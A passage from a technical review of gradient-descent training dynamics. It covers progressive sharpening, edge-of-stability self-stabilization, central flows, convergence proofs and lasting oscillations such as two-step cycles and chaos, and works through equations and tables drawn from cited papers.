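To find out what controls how much sharpness rises, Cohen and colleagues trained small tanh networks by gradient flow and recorded the highest sharpness along the path. In networks with two hidden layers, they varied the width from 32 to 1,024 units and used five initializations for each width. The wider networks sharpened less. This fits the two-layer formula and the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the curvature does not change. Networks with four hidden layers sharpened more than networks with one. Training the same network on larger subsets of CIFAR-10 also raised the peak sharpness.

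*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) also finds more sharpening with greater depth and more data, but omits width from its list of key factors because results on width conflict. The effect of dataset size matters most for comparing instabilities with developmental stages, because it shows that changing only the training examples can change how sharp the network becomes.

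### What the data decide and what the step size decides

Sharpening happens even under gradient flow, which has no step size, so the rise in curvature must come from the loss surface. That surface depends on the training data, the architecture and the choice of loss. The step size determines how far curvature can rise before training becomes unstable. When these instabilities occur therefore depends on both the data and the step size, although the usual account credits only the step size.

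Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against training time, defined as the number of steps multiplied by the step size η. Runs of the tanh network at different step sizes followed the same curve, and each left it when the sharpness reached that run's threshold, 2/η. If S_max is the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path, training with a step size below 2/S_max never becomes unstable. With a larger step size, training follows the path until the sharpness reaches 2/η, provided the initial sharpness is below that value. On a small or easy dataset, S_max may be low enough that a step size that would destabilize training on a harder task causes no instability.

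When training becomes unstable depends on both the step size and the data. Halving the step size doubles the threshold. If sharpness rises in proportion to training time, it then takes twice as much training time to reach the threshold. Each step also covers half as much training time, so the instability comes after four times as many steps. Different data would change how fast sharpness rises, so the instability would come at a different time even with the same step size.

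A further experiment shows that the tendency to sharpen persists after training reaches the threshold. Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness had levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. (A feedback between oscillation and curvature holds it at the threshold.)

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, extended the comparison to ten optimizers, most of them variants of momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096, and varied the step size across seven orders of magnitude. Momentum makes each step effectively longer, so they multiplied the step size by the optimizer's response to a constant gradient,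 which is 10 for ordinary momentum with the common setting of 0.9. After this correction, the optimizers' loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until sharpness approached the threshold. The choice of optimizer then affected the level at which sharpness stopped rising.

Lee and Lee describe the shared curve as a property of the model, and its shape differed between the three architectures. But they used only one dataset, so their runs cannot separate the architecture's influence from that of the data. The evidence for the data's influence comes from the gradient flow experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10. At very small step sizes, the sharpness ended lower than it began, which Lee and Lee treat as a separate regime. These runs probably just stopped during the early dip, because every run had 200,000 steps and plain gradient descent at η = 10⁻⁷ therefore covered a training time of only 0.02.

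Cohen and colleagues found that a deep linear network and a transformer did not closely follow the gradient flow path even while their sharpness was below the threshold. The step size may therefore influence how such networks sharpen, as well as when they become unstable.

### Why the curvature rises

Along gradient flow, the sharpness S changes at the rate −∇L·∇S, where L is the loss. It rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also leads to higher curvature. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links this condition to how a network's internal representations change. The condition restates the phenomenon without explaining why it holds in most networks for most of training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) says that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". The available proofs cover simplified networks and do not all identify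 the same cause.

Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, focus on the weights of the output layer, A. Since A multiplies everything the earlier layers compute, larger output weights make the network's output more sensitive to changes in those layers, and this raises the curvature. For squared error on N examples, gradient flow changes the squared length of A at the rate

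d|A|²/dt = (4/N)·Σ f(y − f)

where the sum runs over the examples. This is the f(y − f) from the two-layer network again. If outputs start near zero and grow towards their targets without overshooting, the sum is positive and A gets longer.

Li and colleagues assume that the length of A and the sharpness always move in the same direction. In their experiments with a two-layer linear network, a five-layer tanh network and a ResNet, this held most of the time. It could fail over longer periods, as in the ResNet, where the output weights kept growing while the sharpness hovered at the threshold. Without that assumption, they prove that the sharpness rises at every step in sufficiently wide two-layer linear networks. The proof applies only until the loss is small or the curvature reaches about half the stability threshold, so it doesn't cover the last part of the rise to the threshold. Liu, Zhang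 and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, object that the analysis works only for extremely wide networks, which also tend to sharpen least.

In the linear networks of *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, both layers contribute to the curvature. If only the first layer grows, sharpness should rise under this account, but not under the account in which the output layer alone determines whether sharpness rises or falls.

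*Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) studies a model without layers. A linear model trained with squared error has constant curvature because the gradient of its output is constant. The paper takes the next simplest case, in which the outputs are quadratic functions of the parameters, as in the two-layer network above. It analyses the largest kernel eigenvalue early in training, starting from random errors, gradients and quadratic terms. Sharpening is easy to find in this setting, and larger initial errors make it stronger. Layers are therefore not necessary for sharpening, but the paper's theorem covers only the beginning of training and cannot explain a 350-fold rise.

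Another proposal attributes progressive sharpening to the function that the network has to learn. If two similar inputs have different labels, a network that fits both must change its output quickly between them. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) proves that any training procedure that lowers the loss on all the data must increase the steepest response of the output to the input, if that response starts low. The paper then assumes that a steeper response to the input goes with a sharper loss surface. This assumption can fail. Moving the inputs closer together made the response steepen faster, as predicted, but in networks without batch normalization the loss surface sharpened less. The paper treats this result as consistent with its account, because the theorem predicts sharpening only where the assumption holds. The account is difficult to test without a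 way to tell in advance where that is.

Liu and colleagues trace sharpening to input features that have nothing to do with the answer. Their network has three weights and receives two inputs, x₁ with a large variance λ₁ and x₂ with a small variance λ₂. The target is simply x₂. The output is αβ₁x₁ + αβ₂x₂, and the average loss is

L = ½λ₁(αβ₁)² + ½λ₂(αβ₂ − 1)²

To fit the target, αβ₂ must grow to 1, and α grows too. But α also multiplies the irrelevant input, so the curvature in the β₁ direction, λ₁α², rises as well. With λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 0.01, this curvature is 10,000 times that in the β₂ direction. When β₁ is zero, examples with positive and negative x₁ give it gradients of opposite sign, which cancel on average. Their curvatures still add up, so the loss becomes sharp in the β₁ direction even though β₁ contributes nothing to the network's predictions.

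They prove that α rises steadily and that λ₁α² stays within 12% of the sharpness. However, the starting points depend on the step size and already have a sharpness of at least 1.1/η, so the proof covers only the last part of the rise to the threshold. The proof also requires a bound on β₁ to prevent anomalous behaviour.

Liu and colleagues took the idea from work by Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) on opposing signals in image classification. They report that Rosenfeld and Risteski traced the oscillations at the edge of stability to large features with little relation to the label, such as the background colour of CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues prove their theorem under the opposite assumption, that every main direction of variation in the inputs carries some information about the labels. Equalizing the backgrounds of the training images would help to decide between the two views. The sharpness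 should drop a great deal if irrelevant features cause most of the curvature, but change little if the curvature comes from directions that the labels depend on.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues from the steps themselves. Let r be the curvature along a single step, averaged over its length, and let E be the sum of the squared lengths of all the steps so far. Adding up the exact loss change at every step gives

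average of r = 2/η − 2(L₀ − L_now)/E

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only by a finite amount. If E grows without limit, the last term therefore vanishes and the average curvature approaches 2/η. In Litman's experiments at four step sizes it did so over 4,000 steps.

The identity holds for any loss with continuous second derivatives, even a bowl whose curvature never changes. On a bowl with curvature 1 and η = 1, one step reaches the minimum, and the identity gives an average of 1, half the threshold. E stops growing there, so the identity does not require the curvature to rise to 2. It also does not require sharpening when the steps are very small, because the loss then falls by about E/η and the two terms on the right nearly cancel. Measurements by Cohen and colleagues and by Lee and Lee count against the idea that the accumulated squared steps drive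 the rise. E grows faster at larger step sizes, so the sharpness would also climb faster per unit of training time, but their curves coincide until they near the threshold.

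## Self-stabilization: what keeps training at the edge

When Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at η = 0.01, the sharpness passed its threshold of 200 about 215 steps before the loss spiked. Until the spike, the growing swings were too small to affect the loss. Someone with only the loss curve would therefore look for the cause too late in training.

Over the first 1,000 steps after the crossing, the sharpness stayed close to 200. During that time, training did not diverge or stall after the spike, nor did it jump to a much flatter region and stay there, as it does after a catapult. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain this with the cubic term, the next one in the approximation of the loss.

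### The cubic term

Take a point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η, and let u be the direction of greatest curvature there. Now move a distance x along u. The gradient at the new point is approximately

∇L + xS·u + ½x²·∇S

with ∇L, S and ∇S all measured at the original point. The second term is the one from the quadratic bowl, and it makes the parameters overshoot. The third term comes from the cubic part of the loss and points along ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a displacement along u makes each step reduce the sharpness slightly.

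A valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other shows why. At a distance x from the floor, the wall is about ½Sx² high, which is lower where the valley is wider. A ball on the wall can therefore go down by moving towards the floor or towards the wide end. Its moves towards the floor overshoot and cancel from one step to the next, while those towards the wide end add up because x² is the same on both walls.

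Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two numbers. One is x, the displacement along u. The other is the excess sharpness, y = S − 2/η. Write α for −∇L·∇S, the rate at which the sharpness would rise along gradient flow, and β for the squared length of ∇S. The updates are

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy)·x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − βx²/2)

The first update multiplies x by the familiar factor 1 − ηS, where S = 2/η + y. In the second, progressive sharpening adds ηα to the sharpness at each step and the cubic term removes ηβx²/2. The derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S. Damian and colleagues also give a loss with three parameters that obeys both updates exactly. Its third parameter lowers the loss at a constant rate, regardless of x and y.

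### One cycle, and why the spike comes late

While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes the threshold, y becomes positive and the swings start to grow, but slowly, since the growth per step is only ηy and y starts from zero. After t steps y has reached about ηαt, and the logarithm of the swing has increased by ½η²αt². For the swing to grow by a factor R therefore takes about

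(1/η)·√(2 log R / α)

steps. With η = 0.01 and an invented α of 1, a tenfold growth takes 215 steps, a hundredfold growth 303 and a ten-thousandfold growth 429. (The match with the delay in the tanh network is a coincidence.) For most of this time the loss shows nothing, because a swing of size x adds only x²/η to it. A swing at a tenth of its final size contributes a hundredth of the final rise.

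The sharpness stops rising when the cubic term balances progressive sharpening, which happens at a swing of

δ = √(2α/β)

At that point the sharpness is still above the threshold, so the swings keep growing and the sharpness falls faster. The loss spike peaks as the sharpness drops back through 2/η. Below the threshold the swings shrink, but the sharpness keeps falling until they are smaller than δ again. Then progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again and the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues call these four stages progressive sharpening, blowup, self-stabilization and return to stability. With one unstable direction, the process resembles a series of small catapults, each set off by the renewed rise in sharpness.

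When η is small, the two updates are close to a pair of differential equations of the kind ecologists use for predators and prey. Here the swings are the predators and the excess sharpness is their food. In these equations the quantity

x²/δ² − log(x²/δ²) + y²/α

stays constant, so the size of the swing at the moment of crossing determines the whole cycle. Solving the equations numerically for η = 0.01 and α = 1 gives the following cycles, with steps counted from the crossing and rounded.

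| Swing at the crossing | Sharpness peaks after | Loss peaks after | Full cycle | Highest excess sharpness | Largest swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ/2 | 145 steps | 235 steps | 470 steps | 0.8 | 1.6δ |
| δ/10 | 220 steps | 290 steps | 580 steps | 1.9 | 2.5δ |
| δ/100 | 305 steps | 365 steps | 730 steps | 2.9 | 3.4δ |

Even in the last row, the sharpness exceeds its threshold of 200 by only 1.5 per cent. A smaller starting swing makes the spike later and larger. In the third row, the starting swing is a tenth of that in the second, the loss peaks 75 steps later, and the peak's height above the underlying loss is about 80 per cent greater. The timing of a spike can therefore depend on very small quantities. Damian and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic in their own experiments once training had become unstable, because rounding errors matter while x is small.

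There is one state in which neither the sharpness nor the size of the swings changes, namely |x| = δ and y = 0. The parameters then jump between two points on opposite sides of the valley, with the sharpness exactly at the threshold. The period of small cycles around this state follows from the equations by a short calculation. Write the swing as δ + ξ, with ξ small. Each step then changes ξ by ηδy and y by −ηβδξ, which is how a pendulum behaves. The period is 2π/(ηδ√β), and since δ²β = 2α, this equals

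2π / (η√(2α))

steps. For η = 0.01 and α = 1 it comes to 444 steps, somewhat less than the larger cycles in the table.

The strength of the cubic term, β, affects the size of the swings but not the length of the cycle. The rate α depends on the loss, the architecture and the training data, as progressive sharpening does in general. For example, in the two-layer network from the discussion of sharpening, at width 100, the kernel eigenvalue rises at a rate of 1 when the output is halfway to a target of 10, but at a rate of 0.01 when it is halfway to a target of 1. That network could not sustain such cycles, because it has nothing left to learn in other directions while it oscillates. In a network that could, the same hundredfold drop in α would lengthen the cycles tenfold, to about 4,440 steps, at the same step size.

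If α stays fixed, halving the step size η doubles the number of steps per cycle. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by η, so the period in training time remains 2π/√(2α). But α is likely to change, and the period with it, because a smaller step size lets the network reach a sharper region before training becomes unstable.

### Gradient descent with a limit on sharpness

The cycles involve only two directions in parameter space, u and ∇S. In the others, gradient descent continues almost as if it were stable. Damian and colleagues compare gradient descent with a hypothetical constrained algorithm that takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays within a distance of about δ from the constrained path, and its loss exceeds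 the loss on that path by x²/η.

This explains the two time scales in the loss curve. The loss falls at every step on the constrained path because that path is stable. The swings add a bounded amount to the loss, which dominates over short periods and matters less over longer ones. Training also remains fast because the limit on sharpness blocks movement in two directions out of perhaps millions, and the network benefits from the large step size in the rest. In one of the cross-entropy comparisons by Cohen and colleagues, training a network took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to avoid instability and 1,000 steps with a larger step size.

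The theorem assumes that the network would sharpen further at every point of the constrained path, so that α is always positive. It also assumes that only one direction is unstable, with the second-largest curvature clearly below 2/η. Other conditions limit how fast the third derivative of the loss can change and require ∇L and ∇S to be reasonably well aligned. The swing must also stay above a fixed fraction of δ, which is hardest to satisfy just before the first spike, when the swing is smallest. The guarantee lasts for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). A small cycle takes 4.4/(η√α) steps, so the theorem covers a stretch comparable to one cycle rather than a whole training run.

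Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a fully connected and a convolutional network, each trained with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a small transformer trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They calculated the constrained path separately, then used α, β and related quantities measured along it to predict the loss, the sharpness and the distance from that path. The predictions closely matched training, and the real run stayed near the constrained path while gradient flow moved steadily away from it. Because the inputs came from the network at every step, the experiments tested the mechanism rather than forecasting training from its starting point. They ended each run when the second-largest curvature reached 1.9/η, so the tests exclude the later period in which several directions are unstable.

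The simple equations fit less well with cross-entropy. They predict that the sharpness settles at exactly 2/η, but Cohen and colleagues found it slightly but visibly higher. In an extended version, Damian and colleagues replace the parabola along u with the network's actual loss in that direction. If the valley walls rise more steeply than a parabola, the sharpness settles above 2/η, and if they flatten out, it settles below. In their experiments, the walls were usually flatter than a parabola when training first became unstable and steeper later. The extended version matched every setting they tried, but it requires measuring the shape of the walls.

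The constrained account also explains why the sharpness rose again when Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. Before the cut, ηS is 2 and the swings hold the sharpness down. Just after it, ηS is 1.33 and the multiplier along u is −0.33, so the swings shrink to a third of their size each step and practically vanish within ten. Progressive sharpening then continues unopposed until the sharpness reaches the new limit. If the sharpness had levelled off near 200 because the network had finished sharpening, a smaller step size would not have made it rise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the step size sets the limit. It provides little evidence for the cubic term in particular, since any other mechanism that holds the sharpness at 2/η would give the same result.

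### Several unstable directions

The second-largest curvature usually keeps rising after the largest has reached 2/η, and eventually reaches that threshold too. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* reports this for a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second curvature reached it after about 3,600. From then on the parameters swung in two directions at once. Each swing affects the curvature in both directions, as does the combination of the two. The number of interacting quantities therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of unstable directions, which often makes the motion chaotic.

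The paper avoids this difficulty by describing only the average path, after smoothing out the swings. For one unstable direction, the terms with x in the gradient average to zero because the swings alternate in sign, but the term with x² remains. The average path, which the paper calls the central flow, therefore follows

dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of x². To find σ², the paper uses the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value keeps it constant there, and that is 2α/β, or δ². The cubic model agrees. Over a full cycle, y returns to its starting value, so α − βx²/2 must average to zero and the mean of x² is δ², however large the cycle. With this value the flow simply removes from ∇L the part that points along ∇S, which leaves the constrained path again.

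With several unstable directions, σ² is replaced by a table containing the average squared swing in each direction and the average product of the swings for each pair of directions. The values are set so that no curvature exceeds 2/η. If the network stops sharpening, the correction disappears and the path follows gradient flow again. The theorem by Damian and colleagues covers neither case. In the vision transformer, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow while moving further from gradient flow. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even where the recorded loss fluctuates, which makes the underlying progress visible.

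The central flow omits the delay. In the vision transformer, it was at first farther from gradient descent than gradient flow was, because the central flow started holding the sharpness at the threshold before the swings in real training had grown large enough to do so. The central flow also takes its limit on sharpness from observation rather than deriving it. It describes where training goes once that limit holds, but the cubic term is still needed to explain how it holds. The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it comes from numerical tests in full-batch training.

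Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for conditions under which the central flow would be exact. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a level floor, h slopes along the floor, and ε is small. Training then has three timescales. The swings change sign at every step, the cycles of self-stabilization take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the path approaches the central flow and the cycles become a small correction to it. Berthier stresses that his method matches terms of equal size without bounding the terms it leaves out, so the results are well-supported conjectures rather than theorems.

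His analysis also explains why the fluctuations persist when several directions are unstable. With one unstable direction, a single condition must hold for the sharpness to stay constant, and a swing of the right size satisfies it. With two, three conditions must hold, one for each curvature and one for the interaction between them, but there are only two swings to adjust. In general no fixed pair of swings satisfies all three, so the swings must keep changing for the conditions to hold on average. Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on part of CIFAR-10. As predicted, the fluctuations shrank while one curvature was at the threshold, then grew and stayed larger once a second had reached it.

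The shrinking does not follow from the simplified cubic equations either, because in their continuous form every cycle repeats at the same size. In Berthier's smallest example, a number ζ measures how lopsided the valley is across its floor. The cycles shrink if ζ² is greater than 2/9 and grow if it is smaller. A symmetric valley has ζ = 0 and gives the equations of Damian and colleagues, so its cycles should slowly grow. Networks with one unstable direction always seem to behave like the lopsided case, and Berthier leaves the reason as an open question.

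In the same example, h also pushes slightly across the valley, which keeps x from becoming too small. A second variation removed this push, and the delay became extreme. The swings shrank to almost nothing before the threshold and took a long time to grow back. Meanwhile, the sharpness climbed far past 2/η, and the eventual correction was so large that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance like this push, and that noise or rounding errors would be enough.

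Three other approximations from 2026 average over pairs of steps instead of whole cycles, so they retain the fluctuations. Berthier finds that they are at best slightly more accurate than the central flow, because their cycles often have the wrong size or timing.

### Proofs that training converges

Damian and colleagues show that training stays near a constrained path for a while, but they don't show that it converges. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) add that nobody has derived the theorem's conditions for a specific loss, only checked them numerically. Newer papers prove convergence for particular losses, but only for much simpler models.

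Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, considers a network with two weights, a and b, and a loss l(ab) that depends only on their product. If l has its minimum at some value of the product, many pairs of weights reach it, and the sharpness at such a pair is l″·(a² + b²). Gan defines a quantity from the derivatives of l at the minimum,

P = 3(l‴)² − l″·l⁗

and proves that if P is positive and η is small enough, training that starts near a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η converges. First the product ab settles into jumping between two values on either side of the minimum. Then a² + b² decreases slowly, which lowers the curvature and brings the two values closer together. When the curvature falls below the threshold, the jumping dies out. If the sharpness starts far enough above the threshold, it ends at about

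2/η − (3(l″)⁴/P)·η

which is only just below it. For cross-entropy on two identical examples with opposite labels, l″ is ¼ and P is 1/32, so the final sharpness is about 2/η − 0.375η. Plain squared error has P = 0 and falls outside the theorem.

In this example nothing pushes the sharpness up, since all the minima are equally good. Damian and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that α is positive. Gan shows that in this case the oscillation disappears and training reaches a true minimum, instead of oscillating permanently at a distance δ from the constrained path. Litman derives essentially the same quantity in a different way. For a loss with one parameter, the fourth-order term that determines whether a two-step oscillation can exist above the threshold is −P/(6l″). In both results, such an oscillation appears above the threshold when P is positive. P also contains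 the fourth derivative, so the steepness of the valley walls matters as well as the cubic term.

Tarmoun and colleagues study linear classifiers on data that a straight line can separate, where the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. They introduce the mechanism with the loss e^(−p)·q². The direction p runs along the valley, whose curvature across the floor is about 2e^(−p), so the valley gets wider as p increases. The updates are

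p(t+1) = p + η·e^(−p)·q²

q(t+1) = (1 − 2η·e^(−p))·q

A large q speeds up the movement along p, and that movement makes q stable. With η = 4, starting from p = 0 and q = 0.1, the curvature across the valley is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.47 and then to 3.2, before falling to 0.00000025 at the third step. By then p has jumped to 14.7, where the valley is almost flat. q is now −0.79, about eight times as far from the floor as at the start, and it barely changes afterwards because there is almost no curvature to correct it.

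The classification losses themselves also slope down along the valley floor, so training would move towards flatter regions even without the swings, which only speed it up. The instability is therefore temporary and does not return once the curvature is low enough. Tarmoun and colleagues derive the rates at which the parameters approach the valley floor in the unstable and stable phases, which cannot be obtained from the cubic model. They verify their conditions for the logistic loss and multiclass cross-entropy, both with a linear model and symmetric data. Their setting lacks the progressive sharpening that repeatedly brings deep networks back to the threshold, so their rates do not determine how long a deep network stays there.

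## Lasting oscillation: loss plateaus whose height depends on the step size

Self-stabilization works only if training can move to a flatter region. If even the flattest minimum has a sharpness above 2/η, no minimum is stable and the oscillations cannot die out. On many losses they stay bounded, so training settles into a repeating cycle at a loss above the minimum.

Some of the models discussed so far have minima flat enough for training to settle. In the catapult model with target 0, the sharpness at a minimum can be as low as zero. In the three-weight network that Liu and colleagues use, with input variances of 100 and 0.01, the flattest minimum has a sharpness of about 1, so a lasting cycle would need a step size above 2. They use step sizes of at most 0.1 and prove that the loss converges to zero despite its spikes.

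### The two-step cycle

The two-weight loss from the discussion of catapults, L = (uv − 1)²/2, has no such reserve. Its flattest minimum, u = v = 1, has a sharpness of 2, so every minimum is unstable when η exceeds 1. If training starts with u = v, the two weights stay equal, and one number x describes them both:

x(t+1) = x + ηx(1 − x²)

Suppose that x alternates between two positive values, a and b. Then

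b − a = ηa(1 − a²)

a − b = ηb(1 − b²)

Adding the two equations and dividing by a + b gives a² − ab + b² = 1. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by b − a gives a² + ab + b² = 1 + 2/η. Together these yield

ab = 1/η and a² + b² = 1 + 1/η

It follows that (a − b)² = 1 − 1/η, so two different values exist only for η above 1. The average loss over the cycle also has a simple form:

average L = (1 − 1/η²)/4

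The last column of the table gives the factor by which a small deviation from the cycle changes every two steps.

| η | x alternates between | Loss alternates between | Average loss | Two-step factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.947 and 1.046 | 0.0054 and 0.0044 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| 1.05 | 0.873 and 1.091 | 0.028 and 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.60 |
| 1.10 | 0.815 and 1.116 | 0.057 and 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.18 |
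| 1.20 | 0.731 and 1.140 | 0.108 and 0.045 | 0.076 | −0.68 |

The factor is the product of the update's slopes at a and b, which equals 9 − 2(1 + η)². It lies between −1 and 1 for step sizes between 1 and √5 − 1 (about 1.236), and in that range the cycle attracts nearby starting points. In *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, Chen and Bruna (2022) prove that for step sizes between 1 and 1.121, almost every starting point with x between 0 and 1 ends in the cycle. Their upper limit is the step size at which the factor passes through zero.

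The swings stay bounded because the curvature differs on the two sides of the minimum. At η = 1.05 the threshold 2/η is 1.90, while the sharpness is 1.29 at the lower point and 2.57 at the upper one. The average curvature between the two points, a² + ab + b² − 1, is exactly 2/η. Here a range of step sizes produces plateaus, and η alone determines their height, whereas a quadratic bowl produces them only at one exact step size, with a height that depends on the starting point.

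Cutting the step size from 1.05 to 0.5 at the lower point, where the loss is 0.028, reduces the loss to 0.001 after one step and to about 0.000001 after two. The loss curve then shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, although the data and the set of solutions, uv = 1, have not changed. Training converges here, unlike at the edge of stability, where the sharpness climbs to a new threshold after a step-size cut.

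For other losses in one parameter, Chen and Bruna prove that cycles exist just above the threshold if the third derivative at the minimum is nonzero and P, the quantity from Gan's convergence theorem, is positive. Along the line u = v, the weights follow gradient descent on (x² − 1)²/4, for which P is 96.

### Balance between layers

If the two weights start out unequal, each step changes the gap between their squares by a factor that depends on the loss:

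u² − v² becomes (1 − 2η²L)·(u² − v²)

Gradient flow leaves the gap unchanged. With a step size below 1, the gap shrinks only while the loss is above zero, so training can stop at an unbalanced minimum. In a lasting cycle, the loss never reaches zero, so the gap keeps shrinking. At η = 1.05, it shrinks by a tenth every two steps once the weights are close to the cycle. Chen and Bruna prove that the gap disappears for step sizes between 1 and 1.5, provided both weights stay positive. The oscillation therefore ends up around the flattest minimum, and reducing the step size later brings the weights to that minimum.

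Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, extend the analysis to networks with any number of layers but no nonlinear units. The product of the weight matrices has to match a target matrix. The singular values of the target measure the strength of the separate patterns in it. A network is balanced if every layer contributes equally to each pattern, and the balanced minima are the flattest. With D layers and a largest singular value s, their sharpness is

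D·s^(2 − 2/D)

For s = 10, this gives a sharpness of 20 with two layers and 65 with three. The threshold for a step size of 0.035 is 57, so a two-layer network can converge but not a three-layer one. If the strongest pattern is weak enough, the sharpness at the balanced minimum stays below the threshold and no lasting oscillation occurs.

Each singular value has its own critical step size, given by the same formula with that value in place of s. Ghosh and colleagues trained three layers of 50 × 50 weights on a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. By the formula, these should start to oscillate at η = 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356 respectively, and the number of oscillating singular values in the experiment changed at those step sizes. The network has 7,500 weights, but its output matrix oscillates in at most three directions and fits the target exactly in all the others.

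When the target has a single singular value, their theorem gives a two-step cycle for step sizes up to 2.8 times the critical value. The uv example is the two-layer case, and its two-step cycle is already unstable at 1.24 times the critical value. Over most of the range, the theorem can therefore only establish that the cycle exists, not that training settles into it.

Cycles in several singular values may also depend on a special starting point. In experiments with two layers and generic starts, Chen and Bruna found that gradient descent diverged once η times the sum of the two largest singular values exceeded about 2. Both values can oscillate only if this product exceeds 2. Ghosh and colleagues start with every layer proportional to the identity matrix, or with the last layer at zero. From these starts, training changes only the strengths of the patterns, not their directions. Ghosh and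 colleagues' list of Hessian eigenvalues includes the curvature that would cause the divergence, but training from these starts never moves along the corresponding eigenvector.

### Period doubling and chaos

When η passes 1.236 in the uv example, the two-step factor falls below −1. A small deviation from the cycle then changes sign and grows every two steps, until x cycles through four values instead of two. This is period doubling, and it repeats as the step size increases. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* simulates the same update and finds a four-step cycle from η ≈ 1.24, an eight-step cycle near 1.29, and no cycle of up to 64 steps from about 1.31. The motion there is chaotic, meaning that it stays bounded but does not repeat, and tiny differences between two runs grow. Near 1.6, x also begins to jump between the minima at 1 and −1.

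Larger linear problems go through the same sequence. In two-layer matrix factorization, Chen and Bruna observed four-step cycles starting at about 1.23 times the critical step size and chaos starting at 1.28 times. The top singular values of the two layers stayed equal up to 1.38 times, which is within the chaotic range. Ghosh and colleagues found period doubling in a three-layer network. According to *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026), Liang and Montúfar proved that certain matrix factorization problems behave chaotically and have fractal convergence boundaries.

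Kalra and colleagues explain how width and target enter. In the two-layer network with a single input x = 1, width n and target y, the flattest minimum has a kernel eigenvalue of 2y/√n, so lasting oscillation requires

η > √n / y

Above this value, training moves toward balanced weights and then follows a one-variable equation equivalent to the one for x. With an effective width of 1 and a target of 2, the critical step size is 0.5. Raising η produced period doubling and chaos, and training diverged above about 0.8. With a width of 100 and a target of 1, the critical step size is 10, but a network that starts with K = 1 would diverge at about 4, so it cannot reach the oscillating regime. Very wide networks under the usual scaling are therefore poorer candidates for lasting cycles than narrow networks or wide ones under μP.

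### The other kind of plateau

The uv loss also has a saddle at u = v = 0, where the loss is 0.5. Near the saddle, each step multiplies x by about 1 + η. Starting from u = v = 0.001, x reaches 0.5 after about 640 steps at η = 0.01 and about 67 steps at η = 0.1. These are 6.4 and 6.7 units of training time, compared with 6.4 for gradient flow. Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds about 2.3 units. As long as the steps are small, the step size has no effect on the height of this plateau and little effect on its length in training time. An oscillation plateau, which has no counterpart in gradient flow, lasts as long as the step size stays the same, and its height rises with η.

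The gradient is also much larger in the cycle. At x = 0.001 its length is 0.0014, and the weights barely move. In the cycle at η = 1.05 its length is 0.29, so each step moves the weights a distance of 0.31 and the next step moves them back. The loss in the cycle looks flat only if one averages it over pairs of steps or records it every second step.

A single run can show both the saddle plateau and the oscillation plateau. At η = 1.05, starting from u = v = 0.01, the saddle keeps the loss above 0.45 for four steps. The loss drops below 0.01 at step 7, then rises again, and by step 30 it alternates around an average of 0.023. The first drop is a dynamical transition from the saddle to the minimum. Cutting the step size later causes a second drop, but training stays near the same minimum.

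Deep linear networks can produce a longer series of saddle plateaus. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* recounts that these networks learn the patterns in the target one after another, with plateaus in between whose length depends on the initialization. In one of the three-layer networks that Ghosh and colleagues trained, the loss dropped several times in this way and then oscillated periodically. The sharpness reached the threshold as soon as training left the first saddle, so the two mechanisms can overlap in time.

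### How far lasting cycles occur in realistic networks

Some results go beyond linear networks. Chen and Bruna prove that a network with one ReLU unit, trained to copy another such unit, ends in a two-step cycle if the step size is up to 10 per cent above the critical value and training starts from small, equal layer norms. The direction of its input weights converges to the correct one, but the lengths of the weights keep oscillating, so the network's output has the wrong scale and its loss never reaches zero. In an experiment with 16 units, training also ended in a two-step cycle near the flattest minimum, even though it started near a much sharper one.

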